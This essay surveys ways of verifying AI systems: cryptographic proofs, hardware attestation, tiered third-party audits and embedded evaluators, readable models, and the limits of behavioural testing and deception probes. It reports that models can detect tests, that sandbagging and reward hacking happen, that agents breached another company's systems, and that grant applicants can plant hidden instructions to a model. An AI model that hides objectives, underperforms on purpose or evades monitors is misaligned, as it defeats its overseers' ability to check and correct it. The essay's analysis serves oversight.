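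A third gap is that the committed system may not be the only one in use. American election officials have often replaced certified voting software with updated, uncertified versions to get new features or bug fixes. If the law required a valid proof with every result, outsiders could detect that kind of substitution. But the lender might use a second program to decide who sees its advertisements, or which callers its staff discourage from applying. Those decisions would have no commitments or proofs, so outsiders could not check them.

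Cryptography alone cannot establish an absence claim, such as the claim that the lender has no second system. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) face the same problem on a much larger scale in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They separate checking the computing that a country declares from checking that it has no undeclared computing. For the second task, they would account for the use of known data centres and search for hidden ones, with tools that include power meters, whistleblower programmes and intelligence agencies.

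### From simple rules to large models

The loan rule takes one multiplication and one subtraction, but a large neural network performs billions of operations for each answer, and a full proof has to cover them all. Some steps are also awkward to express as additions and multiplications. One common step replaces negative numbers with zero. For this step, the company instead proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table computed in advance.

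Researchers have proved such claims for fairly small models. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe ZKAudit, a system that proves facts about a model's training and data without revealing the data or the weights. It works on a recommendation model and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights. An auditor can use it to look for copyrighted material or signs of censorship.

Proofs can also cover a model's accuracy on a set of test cases. The triage company could commit to its model and to six months of records, then prove that the model ranked no more than 1 in 100 critical patients too low. Outsiders would see neither the model nor the records. They would still have to trust that whoever compiled the records included every patient and recorded the outcomes correctly.

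Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework called ZKMLOps, which manages such audits from choosing a proof method to storing the results. They tested it with two proof systems, on models that work with tables of data and on MobileNet v2 at increasing sizes. The framework added a stable amount of time, which became negligible as the calculations grew only because the proofs themselves took so much longer. They recommend full proofs for audits on demand, where somebody asks about a particular model or decision.

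Some methods for services that answer a constant stream of requests need less computation than full proofs of every answer, but they give weaker assurance or depend on other assumptions. Under one, called IMMACULATE, the company gives full proofs only for a random sample of answers, and commits to the rest so that it cannot rewrite them later. Suppose the sample is 1 per cent. A company that secretly used a cheaper model for 500 answers would have a 99 per cent chance of getting caught, because the chance that the sample misses all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If it tampered with only one person's answer, the chance would be 1 per cent. Sampling therefore suits a regulator who worries about widespread substitution, but does little for an individual who suspects that the company singled her out.

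Another method, Priveri, splits the work among several parties who must not collude, and hides test questions among the real ones to detect changes to the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues say it takes substantially less computation than a full zero-knowledge proof. They report a time of 22.1 seconds for Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. This appears to be the time for each token (a word or part of a word), in which case a 100-token answer would take about 37 minutes.

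Researchers have also designed full proofs for language models, but these are far from routine use. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, calls them "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. Such a model is roughly ten thousand times the size of MobileNet v2, though the computation needed also depends on the model's design and the length of the text. The most capable models are probably larger, but their developers rarely publish their size. A hospital might be able to use full proofs for a small triage model today, but it would need another method if it used a leading chatbot for triage.

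### Attestation by secure hardware

Bicakci's alternative is remote attestation, in which a processor vouches for the software it is running. He proposes it for a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring guide secret so that applicants can't write for the model, but a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the model and guide it had declared. The check has four steps:

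1. The processor loads the software into a protected area of memory, which even the computer's operating system cannot read.
2. It computes a hash of the initial code and settings, called a measurement.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number. The processor signs this number together with the measurement, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the approved version, and confirms that the random number is the one just sent. An old report would contain a different number.

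For each application, the agency would then keep a signed record linking the original document, the text the model received, the model and scoring guide, and the result. Applicants might hide instructions to the model in their documents, for example in white text, so the agency would clean each document before the model received it. Because this cleaning happens outside the protected area, an auditor would have to repeat it to be sure that it hadn't removed anything important.

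This approach suits large models much better than zero-knowledge proofs do, because the processor runs the model in the ordinary way and nobody has to prove each multiplication. Microsoft already offers a service that runs language models in protected memory, which Bicakci takes as a sign that the approach is becoming practical. He adds that attestation can show which model and scoring guide the agency used, but not whether the evaluation was fair or scientifically correct.

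The disadvantage is that the auditor has to trust the hardware. Anyone who extracted the signing key, or found a flaw in the protected memory, could produce false reports. Baker and colleagues consider states determined to hide violations while using thousands of AI chips. They expect such states could get around hardware-based checks until researchers make substantial progress, partly because the chips may come from suppliers that the other side doesn't trust. The triage company poses less of a threat than such a state, so attestation might be good enough for the hospital.

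### Properties that nobody can state exactly

All these methods need an exact statement to check. Laws often use words such as "reasonable" and "fair", sometimes because legislators could not agree on anything more specific or wanted to leave room for cases they had not foreseen. Software has to treat every case in a definite way, so if the law leaves a term open, the programmer ends up defining it, usually with no expertise in the policy and no voters to answer to. Critics can add that companies will choose to prove whatever is easiest to state.

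Some kinds of fairness do have exact definitions. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system that publishes a model's fairness measures and proves them correct without revealing the model or its data. One measure compares the model's approval rates across groups of people, and another compares its error rates across those groups. A proof can show that either figure is correct, but people may still disagree about which measure matters.

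Kroll and colleagues accept most of this. They tell computer scientists not to expect lawmakers to define fairness completely, and to build software that is easy to review later as well as meeting its specification. Commitments preserve the evidence until a court has decided what a vague law means. Legislators could also list a few exact properties that developers must be able to prove, and state a broader purpose for courts to interpret. On this view, proofs settle narrow factual disputes and institutions handle the rest. The factual disputes must be settled first, because arguing about whether a rule discriminates is pointless until people know whether the decision-maker used it.

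However, leaving the rest until later can be risky. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that an employer needs strong evidence of its own legal liability before it takes such a step because of race. The Court did not object to designing a fair exam in advance. Kroll and colleagues conclude that organisations should test for discrimination while designing a system, since the law may limit what they can correct afterwards.

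Courts will also need experts to help them with the proofs. American courts took years to accept DNA evidence, and few judges could evaluate a zero-knowledge proof alone. But anyone with the right software can check a published proof, so the experts need no special access and each side can choose its own.

The applicant who was refused a loan could therefore confirm fairly easily that the lender used her real figures and the rule it had fixed on 1 March. If she objects that the rule itself is unfair, someone with the authority to see the secret numbers will have to examine them.

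## The view that independent inspectors should check claims in private

On this view, the lender would show its secret rule to an independent inspector, and borrowers would rely on her conclusion about whether the rule is fair. The triage company would also open its model, test records and offices to a qualified body.

### From principles to audits

In the late 2010s many AI companies published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the companies followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), the policy researcher Miles Brundage and many colleagues asked developers to make verifiable claims that others could hold them to. The researchers did not insist on mathematical proof.

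Brundage's group pointed out that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, technology and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety. Their first recommendation was therefore a task force to work out how third parties could audit AI systems and who would pay. They conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to give developers the right incentives.

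In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) set out what such audits might look like for companies that build "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. They argue that outsiders cannot judge these companies from their public products, because a developer may run its most dangerous models only inside the company and may describe its own tests too vaguely for anyone to know what they show.

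Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. An account of how a model could be used to build a weapon might help someone build one, and competitors would want to see the training records. Most readers couldn't interpret this material anyway. So experts with no stake in the company should examine it and publish their conclusions. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers, and the specialists they hire to test their computer security.

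Private auditors would do most of the work, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep pace with the technology. Governments would set minimum standards and enforce penalties against negligent auditors. (Whether the law should make audits compulsory is a separate matter.)

An inspector can also check claims that are too loose for a cryptographic proof, such as "The company followed its own release procedure." She can read the records, ask the staff what happened, and notice if their answers don't match.

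### What further access adds

An inspector who can only send queries to a model learns how it answered those queries. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that serious audits also need white-box access, and access to information about how the company built and tested the model. The kinds of access differ in what they make possible:

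| Access beyond ordinary queries | What the inspector can do with it |
|---|---|
| The probabilities the model gave to each possible next word | See which answers it nearly gave |
| The reasoning it writes before answering | Look for signs that it recognised a test, or planned something its answer conceals |
| A version without safeguards | Estimate the worst it could do if the safeguards failed |
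| Weights and activations | Calculate which changes to an input would most alter the output, and look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose |
| Permission to retrain it | Bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal |
| Training logs and records of computing power | Check how the company built the model, and whether it has others it hasn't declared |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | Compare written policy with what people actually do |

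The last two rows matter because an inspector's correct findings about one model may not hold for the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer usually has many models, and the public one may behave best. The developer may also change a filter, or give the model a new tool, a week after the audit. It may protect its public service well but store the model's weights insecurely, so that a thief can run the model without any safeguards. In the triage example, an inspector who tested version 3.2 thoroughly would have learned little about a less restricted version that the company had customised for another hospital.

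Deep access is risky because every additional person who sees the weights or the training data could leak them. To reduce this risk, auditors might work on the company's premises, on monitored devices, or in a sealed computing environment where they can run tests without taking anything away. The environment should also prevent the company from seeing the tests, since it could then train its model to pass them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, though only on small models not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an adverse inference, much as a court might when a lender has destroyed the key to its own commitment.

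### Four levels of assurance

A three-week test and a three-year inspection can both produce a report called an audit. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell such reports apart. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment soon.

| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
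|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safeguards on and off; written reasoning; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
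| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests on one system and otherwise rely largely on what the company tells them. They can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic safeguard failures, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They would miss abilities that take skill to elicit, systems that the company didn't mention, and anything it deliberately hid. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

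AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, read the records of its decisions, and check that the model they were given is the one customers use. This can expose negligence, cherry-picked results, and practices that differ from the written policy. But the auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sampled are typical, so they would probably miss a sophisticated fraud. They could conclude that they had reproduced the company's results and that the company had followed its release procedure for this model.

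At AAL-3 the whole company is open to examination, and auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. They should catch most concealment, including large training runs that the company did not disclose. Compromised monitoring equipment or several parties acting together could still fool them. The report could say that the auditors see all major training runs and deployments, and that the computing records rule out a secret run above an agreed size.

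AAL-4 auditors assume that a company with ample resources is trying to cheat. They combine attestation by secure hardware with unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, and they destroy a sample of chips to look for tampering. Only an entirely new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, should defeat them. These auditors could state that a company had kept to agreed limits on retraining its models for dangerous tasks, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

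The wording of these conclusions is the most useful part of the scheme, because it distinguishes four results that a newspaper might report alike as "passed an independent audit". "We found no evidence" describes the auditors' search, and auditors who search poorly may also find none. "The company followed its procedure" describes one event. Auditors can't make an absence claim about the company as a whole below AAL-3, and the claim holds up against a dishonest company only at AAL-4.

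Even at AAL-3, with access to every weight, an inspector could find a hidden rule in the triage model only if somebody knew how to recognise it in the weights.

### Companies that claim very little

A company could also pass any of these audits by making trivial claims. If the triage vendor promised only that its model returns a number between one and five, an inspector could confirm this with near certainty, and patients would be no safer.

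Brundage and colleagues' definition of an audit guards against this because auditors do more than verify the company's claims. They also evaluate the company against its own safety policies, the regulations that apply to it, and the best practice in its industry, and they choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They would test the vendor against whatever error rate the health regulator allows, even if the brochure doesn't mention errors.

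Private inspection depends on demanding standards, because a company writes its own policies and the best practice in a young industry may be poor. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards. Comparing existing rules, they find that California's and New York's frontier AI laws leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which the European Union's code of practice and the companies' own policies cover only in part.

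### Outside reviews so far

According to the same survey, most outside evaluators had no more access to frontier models at the end of 2025 than ordinary users had, though a few had more. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, and the risk reports are Anthropic's assessments of the dangers its own models pose.

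For its pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. When it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions were sound. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on unpublished tests and an internal staff survey. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it had seen some of that evidence but did not judge whether Anthropic should have published it.

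METR has inspected AI systems as well as documents. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and approved which private information it could disclose.

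Inspections described as "independent" can differ greatly, sometimes even between the same two parties. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API, a channel for sending queries to a model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. METR warned that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, though a reader who saw only that METR had evaluated the model might assume it was.

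The most thorough review appeared in November 2026, after METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had access to staff, data on training and computing power, and results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main finding was that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

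Readers cannot check an inspector's conclusions against evidence that stays private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

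The argument is fair, and private inspection exists for cases like this one. If Anthropic had been forced to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, it would probably have published very little, and the public would not have METR's estimate. But Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much each one counted. They have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself said could plausibly be read in several ways.

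An inspector can add to a company's report by disagreeing with it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

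The two versions also seem to have differed in tone. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that the private one gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a figure above two as plausible. If that account is right, the public statement was defensible but more confident than the company was, and only people with access to the private version could have noticed.

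### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's reviews mostly began after a company had written something for it to review. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deception, wants outsiders to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

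Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to host independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. The two companies have since kept that promise to different degrees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR staff had begun working with "employee-like access". Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not release everything relevant to safety. Days earlier, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR's November report on acceleration came from an older, separate project, so it doesn't show how the new arrangement works.

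OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published terms in some detail. Apollo Research did so in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and host | Access | Limits on publication |
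|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access like that of the company's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
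| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests of their behaviour | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

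METR also intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an inspector. The consultancy Accenture has a role at Anthropic, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture and already had other business with it.

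Anthropic's agreement with METR goes well beyond AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3, which would put every part of the company in scope and forbid it to withhold its model architecture. OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that OpenAI will decide on any request for more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI has presented the programme as support for a weaker promise, the voluntary accord on independent assessment that AI companies signed at the White House in September.

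Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to work secretly against their developers, whether hard tests can provoke them into doing so, and whether they have tried it during internal use. OpenAI's position is that the answer to each question is no. In four months with selected records, Apollo could find a counterexample, but finding none would be only weak evidence that none exist.

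Inspectors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who believe they could be dismissed for how they talk to evaluators would tell an inspector less, and a clause granting access to documents would not make up for that.

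Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public will get the version that OpenAI has reviewed. Brundage and colleagues recommend much the same division, with full reports for boards and sometimes regulators, and summaries for everyone else. In Bovens's terms, the forum that can judge the evidence is then a committee inside the organisation being examined. Its members can use the full findings to question OpenAI's executives, but outsiders can only ask whether they did.

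## The view that the inside must be understood

Even an inspector with full access to the triage model may be unable to work out how it ranks patients. On this view, nobody should rely on such a model where lives are at stake, because good results can come from a bad method. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a neural network that read X-rays. Its developers noticed that it was using the word "portable" on some images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the state of the patient's body. Such a network could do well in one hospital and badly in another with different equipment.

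### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants organisations to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building a black box and adding a second program to explain it. What counts as readable depends on the field. For tables of data, it usually means a model with very few parts, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

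Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, working from Florida data, produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for only three kinds of people:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

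On data from Broward County in Florida, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of both false alarms and missed arrests. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

*error* + *λ* × *size*

- *error* is the share of past cases that the list gets wrong.
- *size* is the number of rules.
- *λ* is the extra error the designer will accept to remove one rule. If *λ* is 0.01, CORELS adds a fourth rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

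A judge who reads the list can see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they mistype 1 per cent of entries at random, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

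Anyone can also see that the list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no prior offences. A defendant's lawyer can challenge that specific rule because it is readable, though being readable doesn't make it fair.

COMPAS is a better example of needless secrecy than of needless complexity. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. To show that complex models are unnecessary, she needs comparisons between simple models and complex ones.

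Her objection to adding an explanation program applies more widely. If the program matched the black box in every case, the hospital could use it and discard the black box. If it doesn't, some of its explanations are wrong, and the nurse can't tell which. Even a program that nearly always predicts the same result may get there by a different route. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the formula could have used race as a stand-in for them. (COMPAS could still treat Black defendants unfairly, since a tool can make unequal errors without using race.)

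Durán and Jongsma have a similar worry about explanation programs, and conclude that doctors should rely on evidence that the original model is reliable. Rudin concludes instead that the hospital should choose a model that needs no explanation program. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

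### How well readable models perform

The ban would achieve little if readable models were usually much worse. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, though mainly for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Her team gained more by reading the models, which helped them find and correct errors in the data.

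Later research supports her for some tables but not others. Much of it concerns additive models, which work out a separate contribution from each column and add them up. For triage, such a model might be

*risk score* = *f*₁(*age*) + *f*₂(*pulse*) + *f*₃(*blood pressure*)

A doctor can plot each *f* as a curve and check whether it makes sense. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small tables. They do worse when the result depends on several columns in combination, for instance when a fast pulse means something different in an old patient with low blood pressure.

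Large collections of decision trees generally beat neural networks on tables, so they are a harder test for readable models. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares an additive model, which is readable, with XGBoost, a popular program that builds such collections. XGBoost did better on 12 of the 14 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, but on only 5 of the 10 where it was to choose a category. Where XGBoost did better, a more flexible readable model, which lets the effect of one column depend on others, typically closed about a third of the gap.

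A developer who tries only one readable model may overestimate how much performance is lost by using a readable model. In one comparison in *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost scored 0.942 out of a possible 1. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted columns, scored only 0.476, but a decision tree scored 0.844 and a neural network designed to be readable scored 0.878. On another dataset, the readable network scored 0.752, slightly above XGBoost's 0.750. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best at choosing categories, so a developer has to try several.

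So Rudin's claim has held up fairly well for small tables and many classification tasks, but less well for predicting quantities and for data in which many columns interact. The triage model's vital signs suit a readable model, but the nurse's notes are free text. The hospital could build a readable score from the vital signs alone and count how many more critical patients the company's model catches. If the company's model caught no more, the hospital would have little reason to accept a black box. If it caught ten more a year, someone would have to decide whether readability justified missing those patients.

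### Why language models are different

A chatbot takes in text, which doesn't come in columns with fixed meanings. "Discharge" may refer to a wound or to a patient going home, and the model has to work out which from the surrounding words. No model that people can read from start to finish comes close to a leading chatbot across the range of things it does, so a ban that applies only where a readable model performs equally well would rarely affect a leading chatbot. Many organisations choose to keep their systems opaque, as the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone argues in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, but he accepts that the complexity of large language models is a real technical limit. He adds that the owner can still disclose error rates and describe the data and the tests.

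Developers have tried to build language models with readable parts. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested one such model, Steerling-8B, on a triage task. Its computation passes through a layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts, and a user can turn any of them up or down. In principle, a doctor could see that the model had missed a sign of danger and correct the mistake.

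In practice, almost all the concepts had values close to zero. When the researchers changed those most associated with danger, the results were no better than when they changed concepts at random. They conclude that the layer contributed very little to the model's answers, and that most of the information probably bypassed it. This was one fairly small model, and others may do better. But an inspector would have to check that a model's answers depend on the labelled parts before relying on the labels.

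### Why good behaviour cannot prove an absence

If nobody can read a language model directly, an inspector might fall back on testing its behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this cannot work for some of the most important claims. Both work for Lexsi Labs. Their argument has five steps:

1. To support an absence claim, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective, evidence must favour models that lack the property over models that have it.
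2. Behavioural tests produce a record of what the model did under test.
3. A model that has the property but doesn't show it under test can leave the same record as a model that lacks it.
4. A record that both models would leave gives no reason to believe in one rather than the other.
5. A clean record therefore cannot establish the absence claim.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result. Let *concealed* mean that the model has the property and would hide it in every test, and *absent* mean that it lacks the property. The odds of *concealed* against *absent* change as follows:

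*odds after testing* = *odds before testing* × *P*(*clean record* | *concealed*) / *P*(*clean record* | *absent*)

Both probabilities on the right are 1, so the odds stay the same however many tests the inspector runs.

Testing still rules out models whose hidden objectives the tests can reveal. Suppose that 90 out of 100 models have no hidden objective, six have one that the tests would reveal, and four have one that the tests would miss. After testing, 94 models have clean records and four of those have a hidden objective, so the risk has fallen from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. More tests of the same kind won't reduce it further. But nobody knows whether the tests would miss a hidden objective in four models out of 100, in none, or in forty.

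Step 3 is realistic because models can often tell tests from real use. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Random guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Much simpler machines can also behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

Seth and Sankarapu match types of claim to types of evidence, and they don't dismiss behavioural tests. The last column here adds examples from the hospital.

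| Type of claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from inside the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or on sensitivity to changed inputs | Sufficient | Not needed | The error rate for patients who speak little of the local language is below 1 per cent |
| Presence of an ability | Sufficient | Not needed | The model can recognise signs of a stroke |
| Absence of a hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed | The model does not secretly favour one insurer's patients |
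| Absence of deception | Insufficient | Needed | The model never misstates its reasons to the nurse |

Looking inside models may be needed, but Seth and Sankarapu say that current methods of doing so are not yet mature enough to establish these absences either.

Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices largely on test results. Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI is different because engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and physics limits what an aircraft can do, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of the most capable AI models.

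Another response is to claim that a hidden rule could do only limited harm, whether or not there is one. The hospital could support this claim by having a nurse assess every patient before seeing the model's ranking, and by letting the model only move patients up the queue. Researchers call this approach control. Seth and Sankarapu reply that it works only as long as the precautions hold, and that some laws require an answer to a different question. That is true, but the hospital mainly wants to prevent harm, and it can check whether its nurses follow a procedure much more easily than it can rule out a hidden rule.

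### Searching for hidden objectives

Researchers have tested what internal access adds by planting something in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and trained the model not to reveal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

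Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with tools for examining the model's internals did materially better than the team without access to data. This suggests that the tools helped, but there were only four teams, and they seem to have differed in access to data as well as in tools. We therefore can't tell how much of the success came from examining the internals.

In a second game that year, a team had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming, and black-box access was not enough. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that several internal methods looked promising, but only after the game had ended and the researchers knew which models were underperforming. With only ten models and one team of auditors, the game was also too small to estimate a detection rate.

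To run more tests, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and it succeeded if any was right.

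With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool used another AI model to write many varied texts for the model under investigation to continue, and raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. Tools that examined or altered the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on those trained more thoroughly not to confess. One tool that adjusted a model's internals to make it more honest lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator then followed false leads.

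Seth and Sankarapu cite this research among the successes of internal evidence, but it only partly supports their view. It suggests that inspectors should have internal tools as well as better black-box tools. A more capable investigator might also make better use of what the internal tools reveal. Finding nothing with any of these tools would be weak evidence that nothing is there, since even the best one failed in 42 per cent of attempts on models where there was always something to find.

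### Reading activations with probes

The most impressive results come from linear probes, which are simple formulas that look for a pattern in a model's activations. A probe calculates

*score* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

- The *a*s are the activations at some point in the network.
- Researchers choose the *w*s and *b* using examples they have already labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, so that deceptive answers get high scores.

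Seth and Sankarapu report a 2025 experiment by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. That would be very useful if deception were common. But if only 100 answers in a million were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of them and also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly one flagged answer in 100 would be deceptive.

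Researchers can also train a probe only on the kinds of deception they thought to include, so a model with some other hidden objective could give the same reading as a model with none. This is step 3 of the absence argument, applied to activations instead of behaviour. One cause of the difficulty is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, so a probe may detect something that merely accompanies deception.

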